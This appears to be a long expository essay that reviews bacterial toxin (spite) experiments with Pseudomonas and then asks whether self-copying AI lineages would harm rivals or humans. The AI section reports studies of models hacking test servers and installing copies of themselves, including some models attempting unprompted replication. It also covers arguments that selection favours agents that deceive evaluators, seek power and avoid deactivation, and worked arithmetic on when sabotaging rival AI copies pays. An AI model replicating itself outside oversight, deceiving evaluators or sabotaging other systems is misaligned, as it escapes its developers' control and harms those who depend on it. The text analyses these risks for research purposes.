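In this prediction, relatedness means the fraction of cells within the toxin's range that belong to the producer's clone. Inglis and colleagues call this spatial relatedness to distinguish it from the R between a producer and its victims, which is negative. If four equally common strains share a space, spatial relatedness is one-quarter.

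Toxin production should be highest at intermediate spatial relatedness, because there are too few clone-mates to benefit when relatedness is close to zero and too few victims when it is close to one. With only two strains, production peaks when each has half of the cells. Gardner shows that production falls to zero at both extremes without assuming a particular growth curve. The derivation assumes only that the toxin slows the growth of both the strain that makes it and the strains it hits.

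The model predicts how much toxin a strain should evolve to make. Most of the experiments instead measured how well a strain that already makes toxin does at different starting frequencies, which is easier.

### Changing the starting frequency

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is a bacterium that lives in places such as household drains and infects the lungs of many people with cystic fibrosis. Its bacteriocins are called pyocins. In *Spite and virulence in the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Inglis, Gardner and colleagues (2009) mixed PAO1, a strain that makes pyocin S2, with O:9, a strain that pyocin S2 kills. According to Bhattacharya's (2018) summary, PAO1 had its greatest fitness relative to O:9 when the two strains started in equal numbers.

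In 2011, Inglis and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000 cells in each tube. PAO1 made up 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 99% of them, with six tubes at each frequency, and the team counted the survivors after 96 hours. PAO1 outgrew O:9 at all but very low starting frequencies and could increase even from 1%. Its advantage was again greatest at 50%. The clone threshold implies that in a well-mixed tube, a lineage with a 1% share must use its toxin to destroy more than 99 rival offspring for each one it gives up.

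PAO1 and O:9 differ in many genes, so PAO1 might have won for reasons other than the toxin. The team tested this with an immune non-producer, a mutant of PAO1 that cannot make pyocin S2 but still resists it. When the mutant and O:9 started in equal numbers, O:9 had no significant growth advantage, and the mutant did far worse against O:9 than PAO1 did. Most of PAO1's success at that starting ratio must have come from the toxin.

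The explanation is less certain at low frequencies. In 2012, Inglis and colleagues tested both PAO1 and the immune non-producer at seven starting frequencies, this time in a medium with little available iron. The benefit of the toxin again peaked at intermediate frequencies. But the non-producer also did somewhat better against O:9 when it started out rarer. The team suggests that the two strains use slightly different resources, which would favour whichever strain is less common. Part of PAO1's ability to increase from 1% may therefore be unrelated to the toxin.

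### Does the producer lose fitness?

Releasing toxin counts as spite only if the cells that release it lose fitness, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In the 2011 experiments, Inglis and colleagues also grew the strains in separate tubes. O:9 grew faster than PAO1 but no faster than the immune non-producer, which suggests that making pyocin S2 slows PAO1's growth. In 2012, Inglis and colleagues found no significant difference between PAO1 and the non-producer when each grew alone.

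The average loss can be small even if a few cells lose a great deal. If one cell in a thousand bursts, the strain loses 0.1% of its cells, which would be hard to detect. But the cell that bursts loses all its future offspring, so bursting would clearly be spite. However, a cell may not have to burst to release pyocin S2. The 2011 team notes that some researchers think it does, but calls the question unsettled for soluble pyocins, which include S2.

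A cell that releases toxin and survives might gain from the reduced competition, which could make the harm selfish. This is unlikely in the shaken tubes, which start with 10,000 cells. By the threshold for random harm, a cell would have to destroy almost 10,000 rival offspring for each of its own that it gave up before its gain covered its loss. Unless the loss is tiny, nearly all the benefit goes to its clone-mates.

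The result could be different on a solid surface, where a surviving producer might be one of only a few cells bordering the space it clears, and its own offspring could fill much of that space. Counting the cells of each strain cannot separate this direct benefit from the benefit to clone-mates. To separate them, researchers would have to compare how many descendants cells that released toxin left with how many their clone-mates that did not release it left.

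### Local and global competition

The main 2011 experiment tested whether toxin producers do better when competition is local. Inglis and colleagues divided each population into six tubes and started each population with equal numbers of PAO1 and O:9. In some populations, each tube contained both strains, giving intermediate spatial relatedness. In others, each tube contained only one strain, so all its cells were clone-mates.

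After ten hours of growth, the team picked colonies to start the next set of tubes. For global competition, they pooled all the tubes before picking, so a tube that had produced more cells contributed more to the next round. For local competition, they kept the tubes separate and picked equal numbers of colonies from each, so more productive tubes had no advantage. They repeated this for five rounds, with six replicates of each treatment.

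| | One strain in each tube | Both strains in each tube |
|---|---|---|
| Global competition | The sensitive strain took over every population | The producer increased |
| Local competition | No significant change from 50% | The producer increased |

Both treatments had significant effects, but relatedness, set by whether the producer shared a tube with its victims, mattered much more than the scale of competition. The test statistic, which compares the variation a treatment explains with the variation left over, was 43.2 for relatedness and 6.1 for scale. When the strains grew in separate tubes, the producer killed no sensitive cells, and under global competition the faster-growing sensitive strain replaced it.

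The evidence that local competition favours harm is weaker than the overall result suggests, because that result is an average that includes populations with one strain in each tube, where no harm took place. In those populations, local competition helped the producer only by cancelling the sensitive strain's faster growth. Inglis and colleagues report that the scale of competition tended to matter more there than in mixed populations, although the difference was not significant.

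The starting frequency also made an effect hard to find, since local competition makes little difference in the team's model once producers make up about half of the whole population. This also explains why producers in mixed tubes increased under global competition. A more sensitive test would have started producers at 5% or 10%, where the model predicts a larger effect.

The 2011 team cites an earlier experiment, with almost the same design, on cooperation in the same species. The bacteria release siderophores, molecules that collect iron, and any nearby cell with the right receptor can use the iron. Siderophore producers did best under global competition and high relatedness, and worst under local competition and intermediate relatedness. Many strains make both siderophores and toxins, and conditions that favour one trait tend to work against the other.

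### Competing against cheats

The 2012 experiments combined the two traits. Inglis and colleagues grew O:9 for about 14 generations in a medium with little iron and picked six isolates whose production of siderophores, the molecules that collect iron, had fallen by more than 60%. The isolates grew poorly alone. Alongside a strain that made siderophores, they grew better and slowed that strain's growth, so the team called them cheats. The cheats were still sensitive to pyocin S2.

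Against ordinary O:9, the toxin helped PAO1 most when PAO1 began at an intermediate frequency. Against the cheats, it also helped at high starting frequencies, and the fitted curve no longer turned downwards. One reason is that making toxin reduces fitness relatively less in a fast-growing group, as the model described earlier predicts. Another is that the cheats initially gain on the producers by using the producers' siderophores. If PAO1 starts at a very high frequency, this lowers its frequency towards the intermediate range, where toxin helps most.

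PAO1's toxin, pyocin S2, enters a cell through the same receptor that takes up PAO1's siderophore. A strain that evolves this receptor to use PAO1's iron supply may therefore become vulnerable to the toxin. A cheat could presumably escape the toxin by losing the receptor, but it would then lose access to that iron as well.

When bacteria punish cheats with toxin, another kind of free-rider can arise, a strain that makes siderophores but no toxin. Inglis, West and Buckling (2014), in *An experimental study of strong reciprocity in bacteria*, found that toxin-producing cooperators could invade a population of cheats only when siderophore and toxin production were tightly linked.

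Immune non-producers create the same free-rider problem whether or not anyone is cooperating. In the 2011 and 2012 experiments, the immune non-producer competed with O:9, but never with PAO1 and O:9 together. If making toxin reduces growth, the non-producer should outgrow PAO1 in a three-way contest, for the same reason that the free-riders outgrew the harmers in the earlier example. The 2011 transfer method also limited the opportunity for new free-riders, because each tube started from only one or two colonies. A colony usually grows from a single cell, so a free-riding mutant would often have ended up in a tube without producers to protect it.

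Immunity, like toxin production, can slow growth. Then producers kill sensitive cells, immune non-producers outgrow producers, and sensitive cells outgrow immune non-producers once the toxin has gone. Gardner notes that this slower growth is critical for the coexistence of the three types. A producer's victory over a sensitive strain may therefore be only one stage of a longer cycle.

### Infected caterpillars

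The 2004 model also predicts how toxins affect virulence, the damage an infection does to its host. Some earlier models predicted that virulence falls steadily as relatedness rises, because related parasites benefit from using the host sparingly. Others predicted that it rises steadily, because related parasites cooperate to grow. Gardner predicts a U-shaped curve if the parasites fight with toxins. They produce the most toxin at intermediate relatedness, so they grow least there and the host survives longest.

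The 2009 study tested this in wax moth larvae. *Spite versus cheats*, a later paper by the same team, reports that virulence was lowest when PAO1 began at an intermediate frequency, as the model predicts. These infections also contained fewer bacteria.

In the 2012 experiments, the team injected larvae with 10,000 bacteria, of which 1%, 50% or 99% were PAO1 and the rest siderophore cheats. Other larvae received the immune non-producer in place of PAO1. The researchers checked the 20 larvae in each treatment every half hour from 10 to 18 hours after injection. Virulence was now low at 1% and 50% PAO1 and higher at 99%, so it was no longer lowest at the intermediate frequency. With few siderophore producers, the bacteria lacked iron and grew slowly even without much fighting. The larvae died fastest when nearly all the bacteria were immune non-producers, which shared siderophores and made no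 pyocin S2.

In *Interference competition and parasite virulence*, Massey, Buckling and ffrench-Constant (2004) infected caterpillars with several strains of bacteria. When only one strain could kill the other, it eliminated its victim, and the caterpillars died at the same rate as when they carried the killer alone. When the strains could kill each other, neither eliminated the other, and the infection was less virulent than one with a single strain. The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* counts this experiment among the strong tests of the theory, along with a later study that also found lower virulence in mixed infections.

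These experiments confirm that the toxins work inside a living host and reduce the total number of parasites. They are weaker evidence about selection, because a host can benefit when its parasites fight even if fighting leaves the toxin producers worse off.

### Genetic distance and shared resources

In *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance in clinical and laboratory strains*, Schoustra, Dench and colleagues (2012) found a similar curve that may have a different cause. They removed the cells from cultures of PAO1 and another laboratory strain, PA14, and put drops of the remaining liquid on 55 strains from people with cystic fibrosis. They measured how strongly the liquid inhibited each strain by diluting it until it no longer stopped growth.

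Inhibition was strongest against strains at an intermediate genetic distance from the producer. A humped curve accounted for 16% of the variation in inhibition by PAO1, compared with 6% for a straight line. For PA14, the figures were 35% and 4%. The evidence for a true peak was strong for PA14 and borderline for PAO1.

The intermediate-relatedness prediction is about how common the producer's clone is among its neighbours, whereas this study varied how different the victim was from the producer. These can vary independently, since a producer can be rare even among close relatives. Schoustra and colleagues did not vary the producer's frequency, and they say the usual kin-selection explanation is therefore inappropriate for their results.

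Close relatives are likely to share immunity genes, which explains the low end of the curve. For the high end, the team suggests that distantly related strains compete for different resources. Killing a strain that eats something else leaves the killer with little extra food, so selection should not maintain a weapon against it that reduces the killer's own fitness. Such a strain is outside the reference population described earlier.

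To test this, Schoustra and colleagues measured how well the strains grew on 95 carbon sources. Resource use became less similar as genetic distance increased, but distance accounted for only 10% of the variation in similarity to PAO1 and 16% for PA14. Inhibition by PA14 peaked at intermediate similarity in resource use, while inhibition by PAO1 showed no significant peak. Distant strains might also survive because they lack the receptors that the toxins need.

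It is also uncertain which toxins killed the bacteria. Heating the liquid stopped the inhibition, which suggests the toxins were proteins. Neither laboratory strain was sensitive to its own liquid, as expected if the toxins were pyocins. But the team did not repeat the test with mutants that lacked pyocin genes, so other toxins may have contributed.

Mojesky and Remold (2020), in *Spatial structure maintains diversity of pyocin inhibition in household Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, also found that inhibition was most likely at an intermediate genetic distance. They tested 54 isolates from bathroom and kitchen drains in nine houses in and around Louisville, Kentucky, against one another in both directions, and 944 of the 2,862 combinations (33%) showed inhibition. But they found no relationship between inhibition and resource use, which they measured with 31 carbon sources. The pattern therefore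 has better support than the proposed explanation. However, carbon sources are only one kind of resource, and strains that live on different sugars could still compete for iron or space.

The household bacteria were also less likely to inhibit isolates from nearby than isolates from farther away.

| Where the two isolates came from | Combinations with inhibition |
|---|---|
| The same drain | 0% |
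| Different drains in one house | 23.5% |
| Different houses | 34.9% |

This does not necessarily contradict the idea that local competition favours harm. If one strain in a drain can kill another, the victim will probably have disappeared or evolved resistance before a researcher takes a sample. Isolates from the same drain may also belong to a single clone. A survey of which strains can kill each other today is therefore a poor guide to which killings benefited the killer in the past.

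### Letting toxin production evolve

The competition experiments with PAO1 began with strains that already differed in toxin production. They show how an established producer fares against a sensitive strain, but a new toxin gene would have to spread from a single cell. Experiments that let bacteria evolve and then measure how strongly they inhibit others come closer to testing whether such a gene can spread.

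Inglis and colleagues cite a study of *Xenorhabdus*, a bacterium that nematode worms carry into insects, which found that the bacteria inhibited each other more when dispersal was high. Dispersal mixes strains, which gives toxin producers more victims, but it also makes competition more global, which should reduce the benefit of killing them. The result suggests that access to victims mattered more, as in the 2011 experiment, but the study changed both conditions at once.

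Gorter, Tabares-Mafla and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evolution of Interference Competition*, let PAO1 evolve on agar plates, either alone or on a layer of one of three clinical strains. Each treatment had nine separate lineages. Every three days the team moved some of the PAO1 cells to a new plate. They did this ten times, and estimate that the bacteria went through about 80 to 500 generations. They took the clinical strains fresh from the freezer each time, so that only PAO1 could evolve.

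When PAO1 evolved alone, it became worse at inhibiting all three clinical strains, as expected if killing lowers the killer's own fitness and there are no competitors to kill. When it evolved with one of the clinical strains, its ability to inhibit that strain increased for the first, did not change for the second, and decreased for the third. So the presence of a sensitive competitor was not enough to make selection favour more harm.

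Differences in resource overlap could explain this, since killing a strain benefits the killer more if both use the same food. But the experiment did not measure which resources PAO1 shared with each opponent, and with only three opponents, other differences between them could be responsible. Gorter and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not predict which opponents would lead to more inhibition.

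It is also unclear whether the extra killing helped. If it did, lineages that inhibited the first strain more strongly should have produced more cells in its presence, but the correlation was weak and not significant. With the third strain, lineages that killed less produced more cells. The team sequenced the three most inhibitory lineages from the first treatment and the three least inhibitory from the treatment without an opponent. Most of the mutations in both sets affected either movement or quorum sensing, a signalling system that bacteria use to coordinate many activities. Changes in toxin production may therefore have been side effects of selection on other traits.

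Even if selection did favour the stronger inhibition, the harm could be selfish rather than spiteful. The researchers took the cells for each new plate from the outer edge of the colony, where a surviving producer's descendants could grow into the space its toxin had cleared.

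## Would self-copying AI lineages harm rival AI lineages?

Copies of one AI system resemble a bacterial clone, so one might expect the theory of spite to apply to them too. It predicts spite between AI lineages only if five premises hold:

1. Copies persist and reproduce outside their developers' control.
2. Lineages differ in how readily they harm others, and copies inherit the difference.
3. An attacker can tell its own lineage from its rivals.
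4. The attacker's lineage takes up enough of what its rivals lose.
5. Selection changes AI systems faster than anyone deliberately redesigns them.

Selfish harm needs less, because it does not depend on recognising clone-mates.

### Wild and domesticated selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that evolution will shape AI whatever its developers intend. Natural selection requires variation, a way to pass features on, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks expects AI development to have all three, because companies adapt systems to different purposes, copy the designs that work, and abandon the rest.

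In one example, Hendrycks compares a business agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it will generally outperform the first, and companies under competitive pressure will adopt more agents like it. A generation of software could last minutes, and over many generations Hendrycks expects this process to produce agents that deceive people, seek power and try to avoid deactivation. He sums up these traits as selfishness.

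The word "selfish" also fits the biological definition, because the agent that breaks the law profits from doing so. Hendrycks's argument doesn't require the agent to give up copies of itself to hurt a rival. If Hendrycks is right, selection will produce indifference and selfish harm, but not necessarily spite.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, since dogs vary, puppies inherit the variation, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. On this view, an animal is domesticated because people control its reproduction. Developers still decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, so the systems' traits should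 reflect what developers, customers and regulators want.

Competition between companies doesn't have to change this. Airlines compete for passengers, but flying has become much safer because customers and regulators punish airlines that neglect safety. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders shaped plants and animals without fully understanding them, long before anyone knew about DNA.

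The reply is convincing about who currently does the selecting but less reassuring about rival AI systems. People have bred some dogs to fight other animals, and Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". A company might want an AI system that sabotages a competitor's, and might run more copies of whichever system did this best. This harm would be selfish, and sabotage would lose its advantage once the company stopped rewarding it.

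Both sides, including Boudry and Friederich, expect that selection would favour selfish and dominant AI systems if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money.

### AI self-replication by late 2026

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent installing a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the weights (the numbers that training produces), the surrounding software and the environment it runs in.

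In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told current models to break into a test server and set up a working copy of an AI system there. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Weights it copied | Successes, leaving out runs in which it refused |
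|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Success rates were rising quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6% of its runs. In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread to three more machines in different countries after a single instruction, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The spread took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it.

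The servers were easy targets. Each had one deliberate flaw and none of the usual defences, and the models did not have to find the servers. Few internet-connected machines outside the laboratory have the processors these models need, and Air and colleagues think finding suitable ones would probably be the main obstacle.

Smaller models could spread to many more machines. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported simplified self-replication tests with some security steps removed. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could replicate but struggled to complete every step. Anthropic warned that cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading by themselves across devices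 such as smart TVs and ovens (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

These tests measured what models can do when told to replicate. The evidence on whether they would try unprompted is mixed. Air and colleagues cite one study in which over half of the models attempted to replicate after researchers gave them access to a computing cluster and put them under operational pressure. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the capability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

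People can give an AI a motive to harm other AIs. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* that a malicious AI agent was recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. This harms other AI systems, but the money presumably goes to whoever launched the agent, and hijacking another system is not the same as reproducing.

There is good evidence that AI systems can copy themselves, but not that a population of copies can persist outside human control. To persist, copies would have to appear faster than people remove them. Air and colleagues point out that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, expects a current large model spreading covertly to be easy to detect because it needs so much computing power. A small model on neglected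 household devices would be harder to notice.

### What would play the part of the gene

Relatedness has to be measured at whatever makes the actor harm others. In a bacterium this is a stretch of DNA. An AI system has several possible equivalents, and which systems count as related depends on which equivalent is used.

The weights are the obvious choice because copying them copies everything the model learned in training, but a model's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the written instructions it receives, so two systems with identical weights can act differently. The prompt alone doesn't determine behaviour either. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first server, while a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, given similar instructions, refused in none of its 31 runs.

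Two lineages may share the goal of making more copies of themselves, but this gives neither a reason to spare the other, because they want different copies to exist.

The relevant trait for Hamilton's rule is the disposition to harm, whether it comes from the weights, the prompt or both. The replicas in the longest chain received weights, software and prompt together, which would keep any such combination intact, much as the fire ant supergene keeps its genes together. When Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen's weights, however, it helped another lineage reproduce.

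Comparing whole weight files would repeat Washburn's fallacy. A little more training may remove a disposition from one copy but leave most of its other behaviour unchanged. Two companies could also train the same disposition into models whose weights have almost nothing in common.

Selection also works only if the disposition varies, and exact copying creates no new variation. Hintze tested several ways in which language models might reproduce, mostly using tiny models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. In one experiment, each model wrote a program that copied its weights with small random changes. The models whose output did best at a simple block-catching game reproduced most. Success at the game rose from 50% to only 57–60%, because most of the changes that had any effect broke the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Twelve other populations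 stopped mutating, because models that copied themselves perfectly had no defective offspring.

Evolution worked better when models passed on a text instead. Each generation trained a new model on the text, and mistakes in reproducing it became inherited mutations. In one population, the proportion of a model's offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. But a large model holds far more information than such a text can. When Hintze used a model with 600 million parameters to train a new one from scratch, about two days of computing on a powerful processor passed on only a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. Hintze therefore considers evolving lineages of language models that compete for computing power "still far off".

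An AI lineage that copies itself exactly can still harm its rivals. Exact copying stops a harmless lineage from becoming harmful through mutation, but if the first member of a lineage is harmful, all its copies are too. Selection can still favour one unchanging lineage over another. Exact copying also keeps a lineage from producing free-riders.

Copies of some AI systems might differ even without copying errors. Mogensen (2026) reported in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that researchers have built a prototype worm that learns as it spreads. If such a worm passed on what it had learned, its descendants would differ depending on which machines their lineage had passed through.

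When copying is imperfect, traits that don't affect reproduction tend to decay. One of Hintze's lineages carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection, and 26 of them had mutated after 300 steps. A disposition to harm rivals should decay in the same way if a lineage goes long enough without meeting one.

### Recognising rivals, and a reward for similarity

Software can compare two files exactly, so an AI system that could read another's weights could identify a perfect copy with almost no risk of error. But it would often be unable to read them. Over a network, it might see only the other system's behaviour, which a rival could imitate. Exact comparison would also miss a clone-mate whose weights had been slightly updated, even if it still had the same disposition to harm.

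Agents might instead learn from experience which others to favour. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each learning agent an artificial genotype, a short string of digits. Similarity was the fraction of positions at which two genotypes matched, so 1111 and 1110 had a similarity of ¾. After each game, an agent's reward was its own payoff plus the similarity times its opponent's payoff.

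In the first experiment, 64 agents, one for each possible six-bit genotype, played a game in which cooperating lowered the player's payoff by c and raised the opponent's by b. The agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see their genotypes, yet they learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity exceeded c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In the second experiment, the agents could not tell opponents apart, and they cooperated more when they mostly met agents with their own genotype.

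Agents in these games could only choose whether to cooperate, so they could not attack each other. Similarity runs from zero to one, so the reward has no negative term, and an agent never gains reward simply because another loses.

Rosseau and colleagues nevertheless expect attacks in another experiment they propose, set in a video-game world with limited food. In their example, type A matches each of B and C at 60% of positions, but B and C match each other at only 20%. If scarcity makes cooperation worthwhile only between types that match at more than 50% of positions, they expect B and C to attack each other, while A might mediate or take sides.

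One of the proposed rewards gives an agent, at every step, the sum of its similarities to all living agents. Attacks could evolve from this reward when resources are scarce, because a newcomer then replaces each agent that dies. This has the same effect as subtracting the population's average similarity to the agent, which the formula doesn't do. Suppose the world supports a fixed number of agents, the three types are equally common, and survivors fill vacancies in proportion to their numbers. When a B agent kills a C agent, its reward falls by 0.2. The newcomer adds (1 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3, or 0.6, on average, so the killer gains 0.4. If food and room were plentiful, the death would not make room for a newcomer, and the killer would lose 0.2.

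Calculating relatedness leads to the same answer. B's average similarity to the population is 0.6, so its R to C is (0.2 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or −1. But A may be a poor mediator, because its average similarity is about 0.73, which makes its R to both B and C −0.5. If the number of places is fixed, A benefits from killing either of them, even though it matches both at most positions.

Attacks in the proposed experiment would show what agents learn from a reward that people chose, but not whether selection would produce agents with such a reward.

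### Who gets the freed slots

Suppose a computing cluster has 1,000 slots, each running one copy of an AI system. Lineage A has 600 slots, B has 300 and C has 100. When slots become free, the lineages refill them in proportion to their current shares. The threshold for clones, (1 − p)/p, is the number of rival copies that a lineage with share p must destroy for each copy it gives up.

| Lineage | Share of the cluster | Gains if it destroys more than |
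|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.67 rival copies per copy given up |
| B | 30% | 2.3 |
| C | 10% | 9 |

If A gives up one copy to destroy five of B's, six slots become free. After refilling, A has about 602.6 slots on average, B has 296.8 and C has 100.6. If C makes the same attack on B, C ends up with 99.6 slots, while A rises to 603.6 without doing anything.

The result changes if the freed slots leave the cluster and the owner rents them out on a wide market where A has only 1% of the business. To gain slots, A must then destroy more than 99 rival copies for each copy it gives up, and the attack that gained it 2.6 slots now loses it 0.94. If half of the freed slots stay in the cluster, A's effective share is 30.5%, and it must destroy more than about 2.3 rival copies for each one it gives up. A commercial data centre is probably closer to the wide market, since its owner can rent machines to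 anyone who pays.

If the attack destroys the hardware, no lineage gets the slots. A dead bacterium cannot be restarted, but if B's owners can restart the lost copies from a stored file and reclaim their slots, B loses little more than time.

The cluster's owner may also retaliate. If the owner detects one attack in ten and takes 50 slots from A each time, A loses an average of five slots per attack, more than the 2.6 it gains.

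If each slot runs a separate copy, A's successful attack is spiteful, like a bacterium bursting to release its toxin. If a single program controls all 600 slots, an attack with the same slot numbers is selfish, because the program gives up one slot and ends up with more than it had.

A lineage can also grow while the disposition to harm becomes rarer. Suppose A and B both have the disposition and only C lacks it. When A attacks B, A and C both gain slots, and the total held by systems with the disposition falls from 900 to about 899.4.

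### When descendants are designed

The biological models assume that parents pass on their traits with few changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with design. In the model, each AI program designs its successors, which may be very different from it. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans allocate to its descendants. The possible programs form a branching tree, and a lineage never returns to an earlier design.

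In the long run, a lineage's success depends on how well its programs design successors. Suppose program X receives enough computing power for two descendants, each of which receives only enough to replace itself. Program Y has one descendant, but every later program in its line has 1.5 on average. In the third generation, X has two descendants and Y has an average of 2.25, and Y's lead keeps growing. Harris calls a lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation its lineage exponent.

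Average fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program designs a worse successor, selection has no improvements to favor, and fitness can fall towards zero. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. The locked copies protect each improvement from later design mistakes.

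Even then, selection improves whatever earns computing power, which may differ from what people want. If an AI system's fitness is the sum of two contributions that evolve independently, one from real ability and one from deceiving its evaluators, then both rise to their maximum under the same conditions. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people but could still reward systems that exploit flaws in the tests.

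By the same reasoning, sabotage would spread if it increased the saboteur's own allocation, but this would be selfish harm rather than spite. The model cannot represent spite because each program's fitness depends only on the program itself, so no program can lower a rival's fitness. Harris notes that the model omits, among other things, strategic interaction between lineages. The model therefore neither predicts nor rules out harm between them.

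Darwinian predictions are less reliable when descendants are designed. Price's equation, in its full form, has one term for selection and another for differences between parents and offspring, and design can make the second term much larger. Suppose 10% of AI systems have a disposition to harm rivals that gives them 20% more descendants. Selection alone would raise the proportion to 11.8% in one generation. If designers remove the disposition from a quarter of the descendants that would have inherited it, the proportion falls to 8.8%. If they instead add it to 5% of the descendants of systems without it, the proportion rises to 16.2%. In both cases, redesign has a larger effect than selection.

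Redesign could therefore spread harm as well as prevent it. Because a company can update every copy of a widely used system at once, an AI lineage could acquire a disposition to harm when it already holds most of the slots. This would remove the barrier that stops harmers from spreading when they are rare.

AI systems that escaped human control would not necessarily evolve by blind selection. Boudry and Friederich think that intelligent systems would probably plan their own development. Blind selection would matter most if systems copied themselves many times without anyone updating them and some copying errors survived. Simple replicators on neglected devices fit this description better than the most capable models do.

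### Gaining without harming

A system that can plan may find better uses for its resources than attacking rivals. The simplest is to expand into unused capacity. If a lineage gives up one copy to start five on idle machines, it gains four, whatever its share of the cluster. If A instead gives up one copy to destroy five of B's, A gains only 2.6 and C loses 0.4. Expansion also gives B no reason to retaliate, but its advantage disappears once the idle machines run out.

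Trade can benefit two lineages that are good at different tasks, but it can hurt a third if capacity is limited. Suppose A and C exchange work, and each can then run 10% more copies. If there is spare capacity, A grows to 660 slots and C to 110, while B keeps its 300. If the cluster is full and the three lineages compete for its 1,000 slots, A ends up with about 617, C with 103 and B with 280, so B loses 20 slots even though neither A nor C attacked it.

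A lineage could also copy whatever makes its rival successful. Companies already borrow ideas from one another, and Boudry and Friederich expect even more borrowing in AI, especially where developers release their models openly. They argue that natural selection has less influence when features move freely between lineages, because the lineages become harder to tell apart. Copying can also change relatedness. If A copies the part of B that causes harm, the two become positively related at that trait but still compete for slots.

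Lineages could go further and merge. Hintze cites experiments in which researchers combined the weights of different models and selected among the results. If B and C merged into one lineage, they would no longer gain by attacking each other. But the merged lineage would have 400 slots, so it would gain from attacking A if it destroyed more than 1.5 copies for each one it gave up. On their own, B would have to destroy more than 2.3 and C more than nine.

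## Would the same logic make AI lineages hostile to humans?

Hendrycks also uses kin selection to predict how AI systems will treat people. He argues that keeping humans alive would not help an AI system spread its own information, because humans are too different from it. AI systems will be much more closely related to one another, so kin selection should bias them toward each other and against us. He adds that people are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and would not like AI systems to treat them as people treat cows.

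### The kinship argument

Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round. He writes that "kin selection only happens when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness", and that this will not be true between humans and AI. Altruism spreads when RB is greater than C, so C/B must be smaller than R. Under the reversed rule, selection would not favour a sibling giving up one offspring so that another can raise three, as in the earlier example, but it would favour giving up three so that the other could raise one. The reversed rule would also make AI systems altruistic towards humans if their relatedness to humans is zero, because any costly help has a cost-benefit ratio above zero.

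With the inequality corrected, Hendrycks is right that selection would not favour helping humans at a net fitness cost if their R is zero. It would not favour harming them at a net cost either, so the rule predicts indifference rather than spite.

AI systems could also help humans a great deal even if R, the relatedness between them, is zero. If people run more copies of a system because it serves them well, the system gains by serving them. Biologists would call this mutual benefit, which doesn't require relatedness.

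The comparison with cows weakens the argument. People eat cows even though they share far more genes with them than with any AI system. This genetic similarity is the overall resemblance Washburn had in mind. Farmers kill cattle to sell the meat, which is selfish harm, and they breed more cattle for the same reason. If kinship doesn't explain how people treat cows, a lack of it is a poor guide to how AI systems would treat people.

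Hendrycks's second argument is about selection between groups. He expects groups of only AI systems to outcompete mixed groups unless the humans add something. He also expects this competition to make members kind to each other and vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to neighbouring troops. But rival chimpanzee troops belong to the same species, so if the analogy holds, the rival groups could just as well be two companies, each with its own staff and AI systems. Whether humans add anything to such a group is a separate question, about dependence.

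### Can a human be related to an AI system?

R compares carriers of a trait with non-carriers that compete for the same places. People and AI systems don't obviously form one such population. Biologists face the same difficulty with two species. *Plant cooperation* takes the strict view that altruism can evolve only within a species, but *Genetics of mutualism* (Frank 1994) found that costly help for another species can spread more easily if helpers in one species tend to live near helpers in the other.

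*Can natural selection favour altruism between species?* (Wyatt, West and Gardner, 2013) models a line of patches, each with one member of each of two species. A helper gives up some of its own fertility to increase its partner's. Because neighbours' offspring fill any vacancy, helpers of the two species can end up living side by side. Selection can then favour helping even though helpers do not choose whom they help. However, the help must increase the partner's fertility by more than six times an individual's normal fertility.

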